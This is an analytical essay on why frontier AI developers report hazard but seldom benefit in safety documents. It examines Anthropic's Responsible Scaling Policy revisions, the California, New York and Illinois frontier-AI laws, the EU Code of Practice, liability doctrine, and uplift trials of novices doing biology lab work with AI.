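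The dispute is good evidence that developers claim benefits early and generously, but weaker evidence that they should keep such claims out of safety reports. Scientists could challenge the enzyme claim within days because it was public and specific. A general statement that AI will transform medicine would be harder to challenge. Developers have an interest in the hazard figures too, and the usual remedy is to let outsiders such as SecureBio and METR check some of the work. Outsiders could check benefit figures in the same way.

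### The judgement inside a threshold

A cinema owner can't use a good film to excuse a missing exit, but someone has to decide how many exits are enough. Ten more would make the building a little safer and perhaps too expensive to run. Closing the cinema would remove the risk of a fire during a film. The authorities accept some risk because people like going to the cinema, even if the fire code has nothing in it about films.

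Capability thresholds depend on the same kind of judgement. A developer concerned only with danger would release no capable models. Anthropic committed in version 2.2 to keeping risks below "acceptable levels", and a risk of mass death seems acceptable only if something is gained in return. The company writes that it "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" in developing its standards, and that safeguards should be proportional to risk so as not to hinder progress unnecessarily. It does not explain which risks and benefits it considered or how they compared.

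Benefit also influenced which dangers got a threshold. Anthropic set one for biological weapons, where it expected no offsetting gain for defenders, but not for cyberattacks. It promised to keep assessing the danger of cyberattacks, and acknowledged that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use similar abilities. Treating the two differently may well be right, since a model that finds a security flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it. But doing so relies on a judgement about how useful the model is, while the policy's thresholds mention only harm.

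The threshold for novel weapons shows how much can depend on wording. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19 in version 3.0. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. On a literal reading of the earlier wording, a model that could help cause a second COVID-19 but nothing worse would have stayed below the threshold.

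Anthropic said it revised the wording to follow the threat more closely. But the new wording could also make the threshold apply to more models, each of which would need protections covering a wider range of uses, and those protections would likely block more research. Measuring hazard alone isn't enough to judge whether the revision is worth that loss.

Defenders of hazard-only reporting can argue that a developer could weigh benefits carefully when it writes its safety framework, then refuse to reconsider them at each release, when competitors are close and the launch is already scheduled. Similarly, legislators consider journey times when they set a speed limit, but a driver with an urgent meeting still has to obey it. This is a strong argument for keeping benefit out of the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't justify hiding the original weighing, which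 takes up a single sentence in version 2.2.

### How benefit entered Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opens with the hope that AI will speed up scientific discovery, transform healthcare and improve education. But Anthropic's main promise in it was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Once the safeguards were good enough, the company could release a model without showing any benefit.

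Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic committed to publishing its reasoning on whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Four revisions between April and July mostly concerned other matters, such as outside review and the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 retains the test of whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic also kept its praise of benefits, which was still at the top of its web page about the policy in May.

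Version 3.4 also sets requirements for when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its models add little to the risk competitors already make unavoidable. Anthropic would then have to set out the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, compare itself with competitors, and describe what it had done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the risk report, not only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

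So Anthropic must give its most detailed account of benefit when the risk is highest. The only benefits the policy names at this point are the company's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. It doesn't mention medicine, which may help explain why the February risk report focused so much on the company itself.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the evidence is uncertain, and its example was biology. The models pass most of Anthropic's quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials have not settled the question, partly because stronger models are available by the time a trial ends. The second reason was that, in Anthropic's view, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.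 The third was its doubt that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

A collective action problem underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research.

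Karnofsky's reasons overlap with these but differ in emphasis. He describes the change as correcting design flaws and denies that it was made because today's models are very dangerous. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because very burdensome rules with small safety gains can distract the people responsible for safety and provoke a backlash. He also thought that the old policy had begun to distort risk assessment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

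Leaving benefit out of safety reports is meant to protect the assessment from commercial interests, but a company that can't openly argue that a benefit justifies a risk may be tempted to find that the risk is smaller. Commercial pressure would then affect the hazard figure itself, where readers are less likely to notice it.

None of the stated reasons explains why Anthropic added the requirement about benefits in particular. The most likely explanation is that the rewrite left the company without its earlier justification for releasing models. A company can justify each release by pointing to a promise to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. Once it allows itself to go ahead in an industry where the risk is high, it needs another justification, and benefit is the obvious one.

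### Whether the change loosened a commitment

Critics noticed that Anthropic began to require an argument from benefit just as it stopped promising to pause. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that such complaints probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make when the company goes public.

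thezvi concedes that a risk-benefit determination is "how everything always works in the end", but sees the requirement as another step towards not letting risks stop the company. Anthropic writes the argument and also judges whether it is good enough, and thezvi expects that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. After the August risk report, thezvi went further and doubted that a section on benefits belonged in such a document at all.

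Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the footnote, and using the footnote would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why. They also value the risk reports, because no other frontier developer gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

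They worry most about reports that find the risk unacceptably high. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a report defending the release anyway would have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework", because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

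The critics are right that the new policy binds Anthropic less tightly, but the requirement to discuss benefits isn't necessarily the reason. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and still explained its models' benefits, or dropped the promise and explained nothing, which would have been worse. The policy's weakness is that it requires Anthropic to state whether the benefits justify the risks but doesn't specify what happens if the answer is no. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide what to do about a model that is already on sale.

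## The explanation from law and liability

Anthropic's own policy requires its risk reports to discuss benefits, but the law now requires some of its hazard reporting. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments since January 2026. The European Union has comparable rules, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Developers may therefore report hazard simply because the law requires it. Their lawyers may also prefer to leave out claims of benefit in case someone uses them against the company in court. Both explanations are plausible, but developers wrote reports that focused on hazard before any of these laws existed, and they claim benefits freely in their advertising.

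### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, which for biology means "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon.

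A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets thresholds for such risks. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information meets the reporting requirement.

Suppose a model helps laboratories find a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, but could also give expert help with a weapon that would kill 60. The legal definition covers the 60 deaths but does not take into account the 10,000 lives saved. It does allow one kind of comparison, because it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can therefore disregard what is already in a textbook, but not what a competitor's model would also provide, so the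 definition covers more than marginal risk.

The part of the transparency report closest to benefit is a line on the model's intended uses. A developer could comply by writing "drug discovery" there, without evidence that anyone had discovered a drug. Benefit is more prominent in the findings at the start of SB 53, where California's legislators mention advances in medicine and state that policy should balance AI's benefits against material risks. However, findings create no duties, and of the two, the law requires developers to report only on the risks.

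New York amended its RAISE Act after passing it, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same contents in the transparency report. It is stricter in some other respects, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

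Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker presented it as a guardrail for "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), but the published reports again concern risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. A system card can again satisfy the reporting duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

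The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits would start in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version of the bill from before the governor signed it. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its duties and assess its internal controls, but would not judge whether a model's benefits justified its risks.

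Lawyers at the firm Akerman compare SB 315 loosely to American securities law, because the state leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad. But a company selling shares has to describe its business as well as its risk factors, so that investors can weigh one against the other. An AI developer has to disclose only the risks in its transparency report, and can choose whether to add anything else.

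### Acceptable risk in the European Code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

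Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the relevant part of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for each, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the model with tiers it has defined mainly by capability, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

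The Code lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate" or in numbers, and one of its examples multiplies a range of probabilities by a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore put a monetary value on the harm its model might do, but the Code has no equivalent step for estimating the model's benefits.

Developers record the outcome in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office and publish summaries as necessary. The report has to describe the model's capabilities and how people have used it or are likely to, which leaves some room to mention medical research. An argument from benefit would fit best in the section called "Reasons for proceeding", but there the Code requires developers to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how they made their decision.

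The Code's introductory recitals do mention benefit. Developers who sign it recognise that better safety methods include those that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The concern is that safeguards could remove useful capabilities, but the Code does not require developers to measure how much biomedical capability their safeguards remove, so a company could comply fully without finding out.

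A developer might still argue that a risk is acceptable because the benefits are large. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, and it lets companies add "other suitable metrics" to their tiers. But the developer would have to explain how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and few companies would want to be the first to make that case to regulators who read the rest of the report as a document about harm.

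### Penalties and false statements

| Law | When the duties apply | Main documents | Maximum penalty | Closest provision to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Safety framework and Model Report, both for the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Recital on preserving biomedical capabilities |
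| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework and transparency report | $1 million per violation | Intended uses, and findings that mention medicine |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework and transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Intended uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Safety framework, transparency report and annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Intended uses |

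The European penalties are much the largest. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be

3% × €20 billion = €600 million,

several hundred times the most that California can recover for one violation. A company of that size could pay the Californian penalty out of petty cash, though it might worry more about the publicity.

All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would probably break this rule if it wrote that its model could not help anyone make a weapon when its own tests suggested otherwise. Claiming that the model had found twice as many drug targets as it really had would not break the rule, unless the claim also misled readers about risk. "The benefits outweigh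 the risks" is a borderline case because it is partly about risk.

These rules give developers a reason to be careful with their hazard figures, but hardly any reason to avoid benefit figures. If fear of the new penalties shaped the reports, developers would shorten the hazard sections as far as the law allowed.

### Hazard-led reports came before the laws

OpenAI was already reporting hazard and capability separately in March 2023, when it published its system card for GPT-4. The card covered dangers such as harmful advice, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with weapons, while the main technical report gave the model's results on the bar exam and other tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, ranked models by danger on a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens.

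Other companies followed, also voluntarily. According to METR, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

California tried to legislate in 2024 with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By the time SB 53 passed, developers had been routinely publishing system cards with biology sections for some time. In their findings, the legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislators used nearly the same words. Both states then let developers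 comply by publishing system cards, which developers had invented themselves.

The laws can't be the origin of the practice, because legislators largely adopted what the companies were already doing, including their focus on hazard. The companies may have been anticipating regulation in 2023, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier. But they could not have copied definitions that California adopted only in 2025, and Anthropic gave its own reasons for basing thresholds on danger.

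A law can still preserve a practice it did not create. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework has to publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow the framework. A developer considering a promise to measure benefit might therefore put it in another document, where breaking it would not risk a penalty.

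Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" in separate compliance frameworks. The policy uses the term in its ordinary sense and contains the requirement to explain whether benefits justify risks. Anthropic says it separates the documents to keep the policy focused on its most important safety measures, so avoiding penalties may not have been the motive.

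Developments since SB 53 came into force are also evidence against the legal explanation. Anthropic introduced its risk-benefit determination in February 2026, and OpenAI included a separate section on beneficial capability in its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card in June. Both companies were writing more about benefit during the first months in which California required them to write about hazard, so the law evidently did not prevent them from doing so.

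### What a hazard score proves in court

Timing doesn't count against the liability explanation in the same way, because people could sue careless companies long before 2023. The new state laws in New York and Illinois do not themselves give victims a right to sue, according to the New York State Senate's text and a summary of the Illinois law by the technology distributor Carahsoft. In California, only the attorney general can recover the penalties in SB 53. But all three states preserve remedies under other laws. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

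Suppose an attacker releases a virus after getting help from a model, and a survivor sues the developer for negligence. The survivor has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A system card with a high score in virology troubleshooting would help show that the developer could foresee the danger. The developer would probably reply that the attacker's crime, not the model, caused the harm, but the score would weaken this reply too, because the company had tested for that kind of misuse.

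The same card could help the defence by showing that the developer looked for the danger, compared the result with a threshold and added safeguards. Its effect would depend largely on what the developer did after seeing the score. Strong filters added after a high score would be evidence of care, but if the developer added only weak ones, its own card would be very damaging evidence against it.

Keeping the score secret would not remove the problem, because claimants in American lawsuits can demand internal documents. A court can also ask what a company should have known, so a developer that never tested its model for biological hazard might look more careless than one that did. Fear of negligence claims is therefore a good reason to test and to act on the results, but a weaker reason to publish them. Publication might count as a warning to customers, but most victims of a pandemic would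 not have read the system card, and reading it would not have helped them protect themselves.

Lawyers trying to limit liability probably didn't design the hazard figures either. Both companies deliberately report upper estimates. OpenAI, for instance, counts refusals as correct answers. A lawyer would see an inflated number that opposing counsel could read to a jury.

### How a benefit claim can go wrong

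Claiming a benefit can create legal risk under several older laws. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have evidence for health claims before making them. If a developer announced that its model had shortened treatment for thousands of patients, and based the figure on a survey of enthusiastic customers, the commission might well object.

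Medical-product law applies to a narrower set of claims. American and European regulators decide whether software is a medical device partly by its intended purpose, and a company's own statements are evidence of that purpose. A developer that advertises a model for diagnosing patients may need to meet the rules for devices, but one that reports a score in medicinal chemistry probably doesn't, because helping a chemist choose a molecule is not treating a patient. Much of the benefit missing from capability reports comes from this kind of research.

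Investors can sue over false statements that were important to them. This risk grows as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, and the drop in gene-editing shares after its enzyme announcement suggests that markets take such announcements seriously. American law gives listed companies some protection for cautious predictions, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A forecast that Claude would halve drug development time would be particularly risky during the offering.

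But all these laws apply at least as strongly to advertisements as to safety reports, and developers still praise their models' benefits on product pages and in launch announcements. They are evidently willing to take the legal risk, so fear of lawsuits can't explain why benefit claims appear there but not in safety reports.

Liability law might explain why the reports' statements about benefit contain so few numbers. Courts often treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible customer relies on, but they can check a precise figure. A company that writes of the "promise" of AI for medicine takes little legal risk, while one that writes that its model saved a named hospital 4,000 hours takes more unless it can prove the figure. Benchmark scores are also precise, but a developer can prove them by keeping the test results. On this account, lawyers would accept general praise and test scores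 but be wary of figures for realised benefit, which would roughly fit what the two companies publish. However, the legal risk comes mainly from weak evidence, so a developer with a sound figure would face much less of it.

### Usefulness as a defence

Benefit evidence can also protect a developer. In American negligence law, a well-known way of deciding what care is reasonable comes from a 1947 case about a barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Leaving out the precaution is unreasonable if

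burden of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a stricter biology filter would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm it prevents is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

Suppose the filter costs $2 million to run. If it blocks research worth $3 million, its burden is $5 million and the developer should have installed it. If it blocks research worth $20 million, the burden is $22 million and leaving it out looks reasonable. The developer's case depends on the value of the blocked research, and a company that had never estimated that value would have to rely on expert witnesses after the disaster. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but lawyers argue about the same quantities in words.

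American law on defective products has a similar test. In many states, a court decides whether a design was defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and the claimant usually has to identify a safer, reasonable alternative design. The alternative here might be a model with broader filters. The developer could answer that those filters would have stopped vaccine researchers from working.

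Under both tests, a benefit helps the defence only if the safer version would have lost it. If a model had helped to cure a disease, and would have done so just as well with the stricter filter, the cure would not justify leaving the filter out. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to measure the benefit that safeguards remove, rather than the model's total benefit. Total benefit would matter more if a claimant argued that the company should never have released the model.

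American courts have not settled whether to treat AI models as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. A court could treat a claim over instructions for making a weapon as being about either design or ideas.

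Lawyers also have a reason to dislike any written weighing of lives against benefits. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car, partly because managers had postponed a cheap repair after balancing people's lives against the company's profits. A risk-benefit determination for a biology model could look just as cold to a jury after a pandemic. The comparison is unfair to a developer that weighed deaths only against treatments for other people, but a company that sells access to the model is also, to some extent, weighing them against its profits. This is perhaps the best legal reason to report hazard without an explicit trade-off. Anthropic publishes a determination anyway, though without the sort of calculation that a claimant could show a jury.

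### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, which had long been in doubt, and its recitals mention AI systems as an example. A person who suffers injury, certain property damage or loss of data will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

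A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. The directive's list of circumstances does not include usefulness, but the list is not exhaustive, and some national courts weighed risk against usefulness under the previous directive. Evidence of benefit may therefore help a developer in Europe, but less certainly than under the American risk-utility test.

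Other provisions help claimants. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, which matters if the third party is an attacker. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and according to its recitals, information is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is only information, while the claimant would argue that the missing filter was a defect in the software.

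The directive is too recent to have shaped the 2023 reports or most of those published since. It could influence future reports, because it gives European claimants more reason to study system cards and developers more reason to check that their safeguards match the scores in them.

### An inference from incentives

The argument that liability keeps benefit out of capability reports rests on what a cautious lawyer might advise, not on anything OpenAI or Anthropic has written about its motives. In its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI says it separates hazard from benefit because the tests measure different capabilities. Anthropic's reasons for its policy include uncertain evidence, politics and competition, but not lawsuits.

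Anthropic mentions law when it explains what it may remove from the public version of a risk report. Its examples are export controls, national-security restrictions and contracts with other organisations, alongside trade secrets, privacy and public safety. The list is open-ended, so liability could be an unstated reason for removing material. But the list concerns material that Anthropic wrote and then removed, and the benefit figures appear never to have been in the reports.

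This silence is weak evidence, because a company worried about being sued would have little reason to say so. Legal advice is also normally confidential, so outsiders may never see the best evidence for or against this explanation.

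## The argument that benefit is too hard to measure

Perhaps developers publish no figures for realised benefit because nobody knows how to produce good ones, a simpler explanation than fear of lawsuits. This explanation has some support in biology, where it can take ten years to learn whether a laboratory finding was worth anything. But developers publish hazard figures based on equally unreliable methods, and the largest public experiment on whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory measures benefit about as well as hazard.

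### Easy questions and hard ones

A hazard test can be useful without estimating how large the danger is, because the developer mainly needs to know whether the model is clearly below a threshold. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If a model fails an easy exam on laboratory knowledge, the developer can probably rule the capability out and stop testing. If it passes, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution without finding out how dangerous the model is. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

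A full estimate of benefit has no such shortcut. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to choose a drug target and the drug eventually reaches patients. Then

realised benefit = (outcome with the model − outcome without it) × value of each unit of outcome.

When a laboratory has used a model to choose its target, nobody can observe what would have happened without the model, because the laboratory chose only once. The outcome with the model may take a decade of trials to appear. To add the health benefit to others, such as cheaper experiments, somebody has to decide how many hours of laboratory time a year of healthy life is worth.

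Early results can also mislead. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. In 2011, researchers reported that a genetic variant predicted who would respond in two groups of patients. A year later, another team tested it in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect. A third team pooled five groups and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. If an AI model had discovered the variant, its developer could have announced a large benefit, then none, then a modest one within about two years.

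This argument unfairly compares an easy question about hazard with a hard question about benefit, though the difficulties it describes are real. It is also hard to estimate how many deaths a model will cause. A developer would need the probability that somebody attempts an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds only because of the model, and the number of deaths from such an attack. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Some questions about benefit are easy, such as whether a model helps a trained scientist finish a common experiment sooner. A developer could answer that with a comparison group and perhaps a few weeks of work.

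### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, about four fifths of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour class on using such models before being assigned to a group.

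Between June and August 2025, the participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask anyone for help. The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, a safe stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

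Almost nobody finished the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so

uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

The difference is far too small to mean anything. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead with 7.8%.

The results for single tasks looked better for AI. Success rates were higher in the AI group on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference met that standard among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because people who keep attending may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances. Participants with AI also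 succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

Because so few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. The researchers decided on this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

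They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had more people reach every step except completing the DNA task. AI seems to have helped novices get started and get further, without helping more of them finish within eight weeks.

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description. Over the weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more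 convinced that it would have helped.

### Little hazard or little help

A biosecurity official could find this trial fairly reassuring. Novices with unfiltered AI models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time hardly ever completed the core sequence, and AI made no visible difference to how many did. The uplift figure in Anthropic's August risk report comes from this trial.

A university teacher could find the same result disappointing. A department that bought AI subscriptions for its beginners might hope that many more of them would finish a practical project, and the trial gives no evidence that they would. The teacher might prefer the cell result, because in a class of 100, a difference of 13.5 percentage points would mean 13 or 14 more students with living cells at the end of the course.

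The same trial can serve both readers, because both want to know how much better novices do with AI than without it. The trial already has the comparison group needed to measure realised benefit. For a student who wants to learn to grow cells, growing them is the benefit, so it can be measured without waiting for a drug.

A reader worried about hazard should look at the upper end of the interval, because the trial can't rule out that AI makes success 2.62 times as likely, while a reader who wants to claim a benefit should look at the lower end, because the trial can't rule out that AI makes students perform worse. An imprecise result can therefore justify a precaution but be too weak to support a claim of benefit. This is because the two readers most want to avoid different mistakes, not because benefit is especially hard to measure. A larger trial would help both of them.

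The trial is also an imperfect guide to both hazard and benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. Real students usually have a teacher, whose help might make the AI less important. Novices also probably account for only a small part of AI's value to biology. A trained scientist is more likely to notice that a recommended reagent is wrong, which may be why other studies have found larger gains when researchers worked with AI. Measuring that benefit would require a similar trial with scientists.

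### What an uplift trial can detect

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend expressing uplift in such trials as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it.

The ratio is easy to understand but depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If 25% of people succeed without AI, U can't exceed 4, even if everybody succeeds with it. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, though in a small trial it could also mean that one participant was unusually skilled at lab work.

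They also recommend a third group in which the AI works alone, to find out whether the people contribute anything. Hong and colleagues had no such group because a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

Most trials have been too small. In safety research, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They give fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect. The interval in the Hong trial makes an average effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and even the lower rates expected by experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed, 12% and 27%,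 were much too optimistic.

Low success rates make trials expensive. By a standard approximation, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an improvement needs

people per group ≈ 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²,

where p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it. Suppose AI makes success 1.42 times as likely. If the task is one that half of people manage anyway, p is 50%, q is 71%, and the trial needs about 90 people per group. If only 5% manage it, q is 7.1% and the trial needs about 2,200.

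Hazard trials often need many participants, because hardly any novice can do the dangerous tasks. Many benefit trials would need fewer, because scientists eventually complete most of their routine experiments. But successful drugs are rarely discovered, so a trial that waited for new drugs would be as impractical as one that tried to detect a small change in a 5% success rate.

Researchers who study hazard also have to use harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly suggest testing whether the proxies predict performance on other tasks of known similarity, but nobody can test whether they predict performance at making a weapon. Researchers who study benefit can avoid proxies because they can, for example, ask scientists to purify a protein to find out whether AI helps them do it.

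Researchers have also used these methods mostly to study benefit. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, researchers have run controlled experiments on people's use of computers for decades, but almost exclusively for benign purposes such as writing assistance and medical decisions. They want safety researchers to borrow the methods. It would be odd for a developer to consider these methods good enough to measure hazard but not benefit, which researchers used them to study first.

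Trials of both kinds are slow. GPT-5 came out while the Hong trial was running, and the AI group started using it for the last weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how uplift rises with scores on cheap written tests, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. So far there are too few trials for such predictions to be reliable. The method also works only if scores on the written tests are related to what people can achieve in a laboratory.

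### Exams that models have outgrown

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed biological risk testing at eight companies for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and doubted that the tests measure the risk. For four of the companies, they found no published information on whether the company had tested for biological risk. Among the others, automatically graded exams made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

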